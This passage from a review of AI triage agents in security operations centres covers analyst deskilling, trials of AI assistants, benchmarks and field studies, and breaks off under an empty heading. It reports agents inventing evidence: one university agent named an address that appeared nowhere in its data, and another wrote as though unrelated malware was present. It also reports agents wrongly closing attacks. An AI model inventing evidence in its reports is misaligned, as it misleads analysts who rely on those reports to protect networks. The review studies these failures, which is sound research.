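The team as a whole gets almost as much practice with attacks as before. If ten analysts split the work by hand, each sees 100 alerts and one attack a day, with less than five minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift. With the agent, each sees about six alerts and still almost one attack, and could spend more than an hour on each alert. If the SOC then cuts the team to three, each remaining analyst sees about 20 alerts and three attacks a day, so they get more practice with attacks than before. The seven analysts who were cut get no practice there, nor do the beginners the SOC no longer hires.

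The attacks that the agent closes, an average of one every two days, may matter more than their number suggests, because the agent is most likely to close attacks that look harmless, and analysts especially need practice on those.

Analysts see 95% less normal activity, with harmless alerts falling from 990 a day to about 50. Those 50 are also a poor sample of normal activity, because they are the ones the agent could not dismiss. An analyst who knew the network only from this queue would think it stranger and more dangerous than it is.

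Analysts also see only one of the agent's two kinds of mistake. It escalates something harmless about 50 times a day, so they may come to think of it as overcautious. They never see the attacks it closes. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on triage agents, also points out this imbalance. In the example, the agent closes 941 alerts a day and misses one attack every two days, or about one in 1,900 closed alerts.

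The research on rare targets suggests that a person who rechecks those closed alerts will miss many of the attacks among them. A more accurate agent makes checking harder because the attacks it wrongly closes are rarer. If it wrongly closed 0.5% of attacks instead of 5%, the SOC would miss one attack every 20 days, among about 19,000 closed alerts.

The same research suggests that the agent helps analysts with the alerts they still read. About one in six of these is now an attack, instead of one in a hundred, so analysts should miss a smaller share of the attacks. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that students searching for a rare letter missed it less often when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained it. The extra trials helped mainly when the target resembled the targets used in those trials. Seeing many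 familiar attacks may therefore do little to help analysts spot an unfamiliar one.

If the agent only drafts verdicts, analysts still see all 1,000 alerts, but as finished reports, and a rare attack wrongly marked benign appears among hundreds of correct verdicts. Analysts may also learn less from reading each report than from doing the lookups themselves. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process from displays so clear that they did not have to think.

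### The case that skills will shift

There are reasons to doubt the assumption behind this argument, that routine triage is good practice for analysts. An analyst probably learns little from the thousandth alert about a software update that they didn't learn from the first fifty. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts coping with a constant stream of poor alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign. Analysts who work like this for years are practising bad habits. They also lack the feedback that learning depends on in Bainbridge's account, since they may never find out that they wrongly closed an alert. In the SOC study by Moosmann and colleagues, expertise did not predict who could explain an alarm, which is consistent with these doubts. Even De Beer, who warns about lost practice, says that SOCs should not preserve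 busywork for its own sake.

Harder cases could teach more per hour. In the example, analysts go from 100 alerts at under five minutes each to six at over an hour each, which is enough time to form an explanation, test it and ask a colleague. Experienced analysts are likely to benefit more than beginners, as flow theory would suggest. Bainbridge likewise warned that losing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

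Some skills can also lapse without much harm. In the SOC fieldwork by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, a portal took over matching log entries by hand, so analysts had less reason to stay good at it. This skill is fairly safe to lose because a broken lookup often returns an error or nothing, which is the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge wanted from automatic systems. Judgement is riskier to lose than searching because a wrong verdict in a well-written report isn't obvious.

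The remaining argument, and the main one on the optimistic side of the trade debate, is that analysts will develop new skills in directing and checking AI. Livingston (2026), in *Is AI dulling skills — or creating smarter cybersecurity professionals?*, asked whether newcomers will build the instincts they need or develop new kinds of expertise. Scott Beale, who heads ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, takes the second view in ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*. He expects people to spend more time asking the right questions, validating findings and applying judgement. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes a similar shift, in which people set objectives and limits and agents work within them. According to SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, junior staff already supervise models instead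 of sifting logs, though they still need mentoring.

De Beer and Goldfarb are among those who worry more about what analysts will lose. Goldfarb (2026), in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, fears that over-reliance on AI could erode creativity, communication and critical thinking. Kjoelen (2026), in *The AI Shortcut Cybersecurity Leaders Should Avoid*, wants leaders to balance automation with hands-on training. Kessel, in *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform*, expects AI to lift analysts into roles that need more judgement, but he also describes a "collapsing apprenticeship model" and calls for formal training to replace it. These are opinions, and some come from organisations that sell training or security products.

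Practitioners are also divided over whether AI reduces hands-on learning. When ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI, 37% said it had done so at their workplace and 36% said it had not. Most (62%) said AI had not reduced the need for foundational skills.

That need is a problem for the claim that new skills can replace old ones. The researcher who corrected the university agent's false report of a database attack relied on an old skill, knowing what to look for in the traffic. The university team offered colleagues its agent only after managers judged them experienced enough, so its users had already learned to triage by hand. It is still unclear whether someone without that background can learn to check an agent. De Beer thinks reviewing an agent's work could become training if the agent shows its reasoning and analysts get enough chances to test their own judgement.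 Evidence from other fields is mixed. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites one study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI.

### What each account predicts

Good results with the AI switched on fit every account, because a capable agent can make up for an analyst's weak skills. Most of the predictions below are therefore about how analysts perform without the AI.

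| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Experienced analysts do worse without the AI than they did before it arrived, especially on steps it always performs | Their unassisted performance holds steady after a year or more |
| Missed skill formation | Newcomers who trained with AI do worse without it than those who spent the same time training by hand | The two groups perform equally well |
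| Lost sense of normal | Analysts get worse at judging odd but harmless activity on their own network, even if they still do well on textbook cases | Analysts who no longer see routine alerts judge local cases as well as those who do |
| Falling vigilance | Reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer | The share they catch stays the same as the AI improves |
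| Skills shift | Analysts who spend the freed time on hard cases get better at them, with and without AI, and better at catching its mistakes | They improve only while the AI is on |

These effects would appear at different speeds. Attention can fade within a shift, while forgetting takes months. If new analysts never develop the skill, the gap could stay hidden for years, until they have to replace the senior analysts. An afternoon-long experiment can test vigilance, but it can't show whether an analyst will still be skilled after a year of working with AI.

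## Controlled tests of AI in security investigations

Researchers have tested AI assistants by having security staff investigate the same cases with and without one. These tests can measure whether AI makes people faster and more accurate, and how often people catch its mistakes. They cover only hours of work, so they provide much weaker evidence about burnout and lasting skill.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

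*Beyond the Hype* (2025) is a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes security in cloud computing. The study randomly assigned 148 people who work in SOCs or incident response to investigate two alerts, either manually with standard Amazon and Microsoft security tools or with an AI agent made by Dropzone AI.

The first alert was about public access to a storage folder on Amazon's cloud. The second was about repeated failed logins to Microsoft Entra, a service that manages user accounts, and suggested that someone was trying stolen passwords. Participants had to decide whether each case needed further action.

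| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage folder: correct conclusion | 68% | 97% |
| Storage folder: average time | 105 minutes | 58 minutes (45% faster) |
| Failed logins: correct conclusion | 63% | 85% |
| Failed logins: average time | 78 minutes | 30 minutes (61% faster) |

The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), a summary of the results, and the times from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. Published accounts differ on accuracy. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts the manual group at 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The Alliance's headline claim of "22–29%" fits the lower manual figures, although its press release swaps the two gains between the scenarios. The AI group is ahead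 in every account, but the size of its accuracy lead is uncertain.

Dropzone commissioned the study of its own product. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the company had no influence on the content, and the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. However, the study used only two scenarios, which may have happened to suit the product. A larger set of alerts drawn at random from a live queue would be more convincing.

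As Dropzone AI points out, both were Tier 2 investigations of alerts that had already passed initial triage, so the study didn't test the routine, mostly harmless alerts that people hope AI will take over.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. These ratings don't show whether the AI group over-relied on the tool, although Virtualization Review took them as a sign that it did not. Someone who accepts a correct report without reading it will be both right and confident, so over-reliance shows only when the AI is wrong. If the Alliance's accuracy figures are right, the manual group was about as confident as the AI group even though it got about a third of its conclusions wrong.

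### Did AI reduce fatigue?

The researchers also scored how complete each investigation was by counting how many of seven steps, drawn from experts' model answers, the participant had clearly addressed. Between the first and second scenarios, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. The manual group's descriptions of its steps also became 27% shorter, while the AI group's became 7% longer. The Cloud Security Alliance interpreted the AI group's smaller decline in completeness as resistance to fatigue.

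But the second scenario was a different kind of case, and participants may have covered fewer steps because they found the failed logins simpler, or harder to document, than the storage folder. Researchers could separate fatigue from the difference between cases by giving half the participants the cases in reverse order. Random assignment makes the gap between the two groups informative, but it could mean that the agent was more helpful with failed logins.

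The manual group had also been working longer when it started the second case, an average of 105 minutes compared with 58 for the AI group. If the participants were tired, some of the AI group's advantage may have come from finishing the first case sooner. A SOC that fills the freed time with more tickets would lose that part of the advantage. A drop in thoroughness over one afternoon is also a poor measure of burnout.

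### Microsoft's early trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft ran similar experiments in late 2023 with Security Copilot, an assistant built into its Defender investigation software. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 novices and then 147 security professionals. They gave half of each group Copilot and asked everyone to analyse an attacker's scripts, answer questions about an incident, choose a response and write a summary.

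Professionals with Copilot scored 7% higher on the multiple-choice questions and worked 23% faster overall. Novices scored 35% higher and worked 26% faster. The speed figures compare the Copilot group's time with an estimate of how long the control group would have needed to match its accuracy. The researchers adjusted for accuracy because many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed, which took little time. On the response task, professionals were 26% slower with Copilot, possibly because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

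These products are now old, but researchers still rely on the test results. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of language models in SOCs, uses these results but notes that there is no standard benchmark for AI efficiency in security operations. It adds that such evidence doesn't isolate the effort of correcting wrong output. That effort can cancel out the time saved, for example if AI cuts the time per task by 23% but analysts then have to redo 23% of the tasks from scratch.

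AI can also hide a lack of skill. Novices with Copilot averaged 9.67 out of 15, while professionals without it averaged 9.07, so a manager who saw only the scores could mistake a novice using Copilot for a trained analyst. The comparison is rough because the two groups took the test at different times and the professionals did not have their usual tools.

Edelman and colleagues asked the novices how the work felt, which is relevant to burnout. Those with Copilot reported less effort and agreed much less that they felt inadequate, averaging 32 out of 100 compared with 52 in the control group. They found the task about as draining as the control group did. They believed Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, although the control group finished only 5 minutes later. Part of that gap comes from the people who gave up, but it is still a reason to distrust analysts' own estimates of time saved.

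The researchers used a language model to count how many of 15 key facts each written summary contained. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95 on average, compared with 4.67 for those without it. Participants could paste in Copilot's summary unchanged, and the grading model did not check for unsupported claims, so a summary with invented details could still score well.

Kramer and colleagues studied that weakness with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together were more readable and consistent, and could reduce effort. Drafting therefore looks like a reasonable use of AI if the analyst knows the incident well enough to notice an omission.

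### When the AI is wrong

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), of Microsoft, ensured that an AI agent would make some mistakes so that he could test whether analysts noticed them. He asked 167 security analysts from outside the company to classify 25 emails each. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as possible phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or spread malware.

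One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. A third saw the emails sorted by the agent, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that an AI was involved.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts and attached plausible explanations based on similar emails. Each queue contained one attack marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as an attack. He told the second group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time.

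| Email and agent's verdict | Classified correctly without AI | Classified correctly with the verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 52% | 46% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 83% | 54% |

Analysts who saw the AI agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. The verdict helped analysts recognise harmless emails, but it made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy when the agent flagged an email as an attack. The order of the emails may have contributed to these results, because the published comparison is with the group that worked through the emails in random order.

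The agent helped mainly by removing work. Bono estimated that analysts could find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if they reviewed only the emails the agent flagged, and attributed 83% of that gain to skipping the rest. Because analysts tend to agree when the agent judges an email harmless, he recommended letting it close those emails without review.

His figures also allow a less favourable reading. Suppose 100 attacks arrive and the agent flags 80, in line with Microsoft's internal estimate of its accuracy. Analysts who check only the flagged emails will confirm about 70 (88% of 80). If they also check the emails that the agent cleared, they will catch about 11 more (54% of 20), or about 81 in total. The group without AI caught 79%. Even biased reviewers find more than half of the attacks the agent missed, so skipping the review saves a lot of time but lets those attacks through.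 After adjusting for experience, Bono found no statistically significant difference between working by hand and checking only flagged emails, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in a trial of this size.

Whether these analysts relied too much on the agent depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the standard rule that an analyst should escalate an alert when the probability that it is an attack is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the losses from a false positive and a false negative. Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so the threshold was 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Participants knew that only 5% of "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, so before they opened the email, accepting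 the verdict was the better choice. In a SOC where a missed attack does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the same 5% risk would justify a closer look.

The trial also provides weak evidence that practice matters. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more experienced analysts. Bono thinks this is probably because junior staff spend more of their day triaging reported emails. If he is right, senior analysts may already have become worse at this task by delegating it to juniors, before any of it went to AI. But he did not set out to test this, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

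Experiments outside security have found similar deference to AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy when the model was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Asking people to solve parts of a problem without seeing the model's answer did not produce this imbalance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. This finding complicates one of the Cloud Security Alliance's selling points, that 94% of participants viewed AI more positively after using Dropzone's agent.

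### How well triage agents work alone

If analysts often accept an agent's verdict, the agent's error rate matters more. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent investigated 794 cases without human help, recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. *SIR-Bench* estimates from SOC operational data that Tier 2 analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The analysts did not take the same test, so this is not a controlled comparison.

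About 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench were attacks, a far higher share than a SOC receives. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 10 attacks, an agent with the same error rates would escalate nearly all the attacks along with about 263 harmless alerts. That would save analysts a lot of work, but fewer than 4% of the escalated alerts would be attacks.

ALERT-BENCH has a more realistic mix of alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a working SIEM. They selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. An agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for and whether to close or escalate the alert.

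Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent, including ReAct, the design that the university team used, all on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design, which was also the simplest, made at most three searches and a single decision, and it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70.2%. Because the model is old, these rates don't set a limit on what current agents can do, but the records of each investigation show where the tested agents went wrong.

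One problem was that the agents often treated empty search results as evidence that an alert was harmless, even though a search can also come back empty because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour. The ReAct agent closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search did.

The five designs wrongly closed 602 attack alerts between them, and in most of these cases the agent had retrieved some records. It had retrieved none in 211 cases. In the other 391, it may have found the wrong records or misread the right ones.

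Agents made more mistakes when asked to check their own work. In one design, the agent reviewed and revised its verdict, which corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79. In another, the agent wrote itself verification questions, which corrected 25 and introduced 132. In both designs, the agent usually had the same information as before and only interpreted it differently.

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent called AIDA, which divides the work among several components:

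1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence to look for. Ordinary software called the Executor runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
3. A second model, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps.
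4. A third model, the Judge, decides the case or orders another round of searches. It may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation has been thorough enough.

In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful logins to one email account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary countered that there were no failed logins and no connection from outside, which was consistent with an email program reconnecting. The Judge closed the alert.

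On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts, of which only 12 were harmless. Processing each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

Debate among the models seems to have contributed little to the fall in missed attacks. All 31 times the Judge overturned the Strategist, it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist without the Adversary and Judge caught 50, the same number as the full system, but raised five false alarms instead of one. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better evidence gathering, including the rule that an empty search leaves a question open.

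### What a replay leaves out

In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker scanning a web server for hidden folders and weaknesses. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced all 220, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA's result. Such a filter would be unreliable in a real SOC, where ordinary visitors also trigger failed requests, but the sample hardly tests whether an agent can tell an attack from harmless activity that looks the same.

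The five remaining alerts came from other stages of the attack, three from a scan for network services and two from an attempt to gain higher privileges on a machine. AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable error rate, but an intruder gaining privileges is more urgent than one scanning a website. In a second recording with a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. That result is encouraging, though both recordings come from the same collection of simulated networks.

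A replay also lacks much of the context that analysts use. The agent can't ask the owner of a laptop what they were doing, and it has no record of planned maintenance or of what each machine is for. It would need that kind of information to resolve cases like the scheduled security scan that puzzled analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues. The attacker in a recording also can't change tactics when the agent closes an alert. ALERT-BENCH involved no analysts, so nobody knows whether they would catch AIDA's remaining mistakes or learn anything from its record of the evidence.

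### The missing experiment

The studies by the Cloud Security Alliance, Edelman and colleagues, and Bono all measured people while they were using an AI tool that was new to them. None later tested the same people with the AI off. Their control groups show how analysts who have not been using the tool work without AI, but not how analysts work without it after relying on it for a year.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes comparing senior and junior analysts as they triage under time pressure with and without AI, while varying the AI's explanations and confidence levels. That would be a good test of over-reliance, but to measure lasting skill, researchers would have to add months of use and a test of unassisted performance, as some trials of learning outside security have done.

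Such a trial could start by testing every analyst without AI. The researchers would then randomly assign some to keep triaging by hand and others to use a triage agent. If colleagues on a shift would share the agent's reports, the researchers would have to assign whole teams instead of individuals. The trial should last at least six months, and preferably a year, to match the pace of forgetting in the meta-analysis of skill retention.

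At the end, everyone would again investigate unfamiliar alerts from their own network, with the AI off but the SIEM and lookup tools available. The researchers would score the searches, the verdict and the explanation separately, because Moosmann and colleagues found that a correct verdict can hide a mistaken explanation. The alerts should include odd but harmless local activity to test whether analysts still know what is normal on their network.

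A second test would measure vigilance by leaving the AI on and making some of its verdicts wrong. Researchers could record every time an analyst changes their mind after reading the AI's explanation, as *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) did, and check whether the change was for the better.

Results for junior and senior analysts need to be analyzed separately because a combined average can hide opposite changes in the two groups. The scores below are invented and show results out of 100 on the test without AI.

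| Group | At the start | After a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors, by hand | 80 | 81 | +1 |
| Seniors, with AI | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Juniors, by hand | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Juniors, with AI | 50 | 58 | +8 |

The effect of AI is the change in the AI group's average score minus the change in the average score of the group that worked by hand. For seniors the effect is −7 points, which indicates deskilling. For juniors it is −12 points, which indicates missed skill formation, because their scores rose by less than those of juniors who worked by hand. If the two AI groups were the same size, their combined average would rise from 65 to 66, so a manager who tracked only that average would see no problem.

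The main obstacle is recruiting enough analysts. If their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the 5% significance level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63 people in each of the four groups, or about 250 in total. Adjusting for analysts' scores at the start of the trial could reduce that number, while assigning whole teams to groups would increase it. Since most SOCs are small, the trial would need a very large security provider or dozens of organisations working together.

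The researchers would also have to keep workloads comparable. If the AI group handled twice as many tickets, its members might do worse because they were exhausted, or better because they had seen more cases. Many analysts would leave during the year, and those who struggled without AI might be more likely to go, so the researchers should try to test people as they leave. The agent would probably change too, so the researchers would need to record each update to know which version the analysts had relied on.

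## What happened in working security centres that used AI

Field studies follow analysts for months as they work on real alerts. They are more realistic than a test lasting an afternoon, but they usually lack a comparison group and known correct answers to check the analysts' decisions against. They are also rare. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs.

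| Setting | AI | Period | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security provider | General chatbot | May 2023 to March 2024 | 3,090 queries from 45 analysts |
| 177 organisations | Microsoft Security Copilot in 89 of them | March to August 2024 | Closing times for 95,522 incidents |
| Multinational company | Tools for searches, incident reports and device checks | July to November 2025 | Field notes and comments from 18 staff |
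| University | Agent that drafts reports | April to July 2026 | 108 tickets from six analysts |

### Asking a chatbot what a command does

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed what 45 analysts asked GPT-4 during a voluntary trial at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks around the clock. More than half were Tier 1 analysts. They used the model in a browser, and it had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems. Company policy barred them from pasting in confidential data.

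About 31% of the queries concerned commands. Analysts would paste in an unfamiliar command from a log and ask what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, often in requests as short as "make this better", and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and those came from seven analysts.

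Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context so they can decide for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the data, makes the same point in its news release *AI cybersecurity study* (2025).

The set-up may partly explain this result. Analysts had little reason to ask for a verdict from a chatbot that had no access to the network and couldn't be given confidential data. GPT-4's explanations also often identified suspicious behaviour, risks and next steps, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still get something close to a verdict.

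These queries could build skill or replace it. Analysts learn commands by looking them up, and some of the longer conversations were lessons on topics such as how authentication works. But an analyst who pastes in the same kind of command every week may never learn to read it. Singh and colleagues do not report whether individual analysts stopped asking about commands the chatbot had already explained, which would help show whether they were learning. Overall use rose from fewer than 10 queries a day in mid-2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, but 34 of the 45 analysts used the chatbot little, while one sent about 600 queries.

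The researchers had no data on the speed or accuracy of triage, so the study does not support the news release's claim that this way of working frees up time for more valuable tasks. CSIRO plans to follow up by studying two years of queries and analysts' accounts of using the chatbot.

### A drafting agent in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied an AI that did much more of the work. Two doctoral students on the team built this triage agent during their 14 months as analysts in a university SOC. The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, each working 10 to 20 hours a week, plus two full-time analysts and two managers.

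The fieldworkers first used the agent on their own tickets. For the last four months they also offered it to experienced colleagues, who chose which tickets to give it. These analysts could send it further instructions, rewrite its system prompt or ignore its report, and they decided every case themselves.

Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts ran 108 tickets through the agent, and three of the analysts ran 100 of them. Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

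| Part of the draft | Tickets in which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Content, in whole or part | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommendation | 74 (69%) |

Analysts copied the agent's draft essentially unchanged in 35 tickets, used part of it in 63 and wrote their own report in 10. When they used part of it, they most often kept nearly everything and changed only the recommendation. They never added an action of their own, but in 34 tickets they deleted one that the agent had proposed, such as isolating a machine or blocking an address, and recommended no action.

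The published counts also make it possible to work out how analysts changed the verdicts.

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, which is good evidence that they used their own judgement. But 34 of those changes made the verdict less serious, and analysts overturned none of the 38 benign verdicts. The agent may have been right about all 38, since most alerts are harmless and it often called doubtful ones uncertain. In Bono's phishing trial, however, analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared. Nobody independently rechecked the university's tickets, so if the agent and the analyst both wrongly judged an alert benign, the mistake would have gone unnoticed in the study.

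The agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts in seven tickets, all of which the agent labelled malicious and the analyst labelled benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six judgement calls. In four of the six, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern but came from a large cloud provider's address with a clean reputation. The agent gave more weight to the pattern, while the analysts considered the matter closed because nothing had got through.

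### What analysts knew about the campus

Of the 26 tickets that analysts changed from uncertain to benign, 15 came from the same detection rule. The rule matches connections to Cloudflare tunnels, which are used to reach a computer behind a firewall. The default address for a tunnel is easy to recognise because it starts with four common words joined by hyphens. The alert includes a warning that a hacking group has used these addresses and a request to confirm that the traffic is legitimate.

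The agent could find the connection and the device, but it had no tool for checking how common such tunnels were on this campus, so it labelled the cases uncertain. The analysts knew that students often set up tunnels for their own projects. Banstola and colleagues call the agent's problem a missing prior, meaning that it did not know how often this kind of alert turns out to be harmless.

That knowledge makes "benign" the best guess for any one tunnel, but it doesn't distinguish one tunnel from another. An analyst who relied on it alone would also close the alert for an attacker's tunnel.

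Analysts can tell the agent some of what they know. One analyst told it that everything ending in the university's own domain was harmless, and analysts could add such facts to the system prompt for future tickets. This would reduce the number of uncertain verdicts, but the domain rule would also clear a university server that an attacker had taken over. Later recruits might see only the benign verdict and never learn why it was given.

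In another 12 tickets, the agent's searches failed to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst filled in the missing details by hand.

### Why screenshots changed adoption

Analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks after its launch, even though the lookup results it reported were correct. The early version presented those results as text, which analysts would not accept in place of the screenshots from VirusTotal, the SIEM and other systems that they normally attached to their reports. One analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which defeated the agent's purpose.

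The team then changed the software so that each lookup also opened the matching web page in an automated browser and saved a screenshot. The first ticket with these screenshots dates from 28 May. Analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots in 90% of the remaining 105 tickets, which all came after the change. Over the last four weeks of tracking, 48% of the SOC's tickets went through the agent.

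A screenshot is easier to trust than the language model's text because ordinary software takes it directly from the source, and the text-only model in this system could not create images. A model can write that a security product flagged a domain when no lookup took place. An analyst can't tell this from the text and has to repeat the lookup to be sure. If checking a report takes as long as writing one, the agent saves no time. Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption requires both accuracy and output that analysts can verify quickly.

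The screenshots also saved analysts work, because they attached screenshots to reports anyway and the early version had left much of that copying to them. Use may therefore have risen as much because the assistant reduced paperwork as because analysts trusted it. Three tickets are also too few for a reliable comparison of before and after.

Analysts also wrote their own system prompts for the agent, setting out their usual order of lookups and preferred report layout. Banstola and colleagues scored how similar each filed report was to the agent's draft, on a scale where a report written from scratch scores about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and devices. The median score was 98% when analysts had written their own system prompt and 70% with the original one. The analysts who wrote their own prompts may already have been the keenest users, so the prompts may not explain the whole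 difference.

Screenshots show what a lookup returned, but not whether the agent looked up the right thing. The agent's one clear error among the seven contradictions came from looking up the wrong thing. A computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address. Some password-stealing malware does the same, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one such program, only as background. The agent looked up that program and wrote as though it were on the computer. A screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine but irrelevant.

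The agent also invented evidence in one of the tunnel tickets. It named a suspicious address that appeared neither in the alert nor in its search results. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. They recorded no other invented evidence when they coded the 108 tickets against the agent's logs, which is more reassuring than one analyst noticing one error. But that comparison would not reveal a wrong verdict based on real evidence.

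### Tools for a multinational's harder cases

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two other doctoral students spent six months with the security team of a multinational company. They worked entirely online and built AI tools with the staff. The 18 participants included analysts, the SOC director and the company's head of information security.

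This team had already outsourced much of its routine work. According to *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, a vendor's first- and second-level analysts investigated most detections and passed on only those that needed more expertise or internal information. The tools therefore had to help with the remaining work.

One tool turned plain-language requests into searches in the SIEM's query language. A second used an incident's logs to draft an account of what had happened, how and why, with the evidence for each contributing factor and a list of missing information. The third helped staff find devices that had stopped reporting to the security platform and drafted emails to their owners.

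The search tool failed at first. It relied mostly on examples from the vendor's website, and its searches contained generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. The fieldworkers added a window for pasting in logs and asked analysts for examples from their own investigations. Analysts were willing but busy, and the examples came slowly until the SOC director made contributing mandatory. Analysts then reported using the tool more often.

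The device tool could remove the most repetitive work only if it queried internal systems by itself. The company's AI governance team had not approved that, so staff had to keep supplying the data by hand.

Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the AI's output as a hypothesis. They considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether it saved more effort than checking it took. As at the university, analysts used AI output once they could check it easily.

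One new recruit began investigations with the incident tool "to get an approach for the investigation" and thought it could help train other recruits. Another analyst used the tools only when needed and said they helped with "things I don't know". These comments fit both learning and dependence. Recruits have to learn how to start an investigation, and this one may have been learning that from the tool or relying on the tool to do it. The recruit also said the tool reduced the lag after a month's holiday. If so, it made returning to work easier, but it could also hide how much someone had forgotten.

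A month after the fieldworkers left, two of the three analysts they contacted said the tools were still in use. Hahn and colleagues did not test whether the tools made analysts more accurate or changed their skills. They call for long-term research on how relying on language models affects analysts' skills and judgement.

### How much time the AI saved

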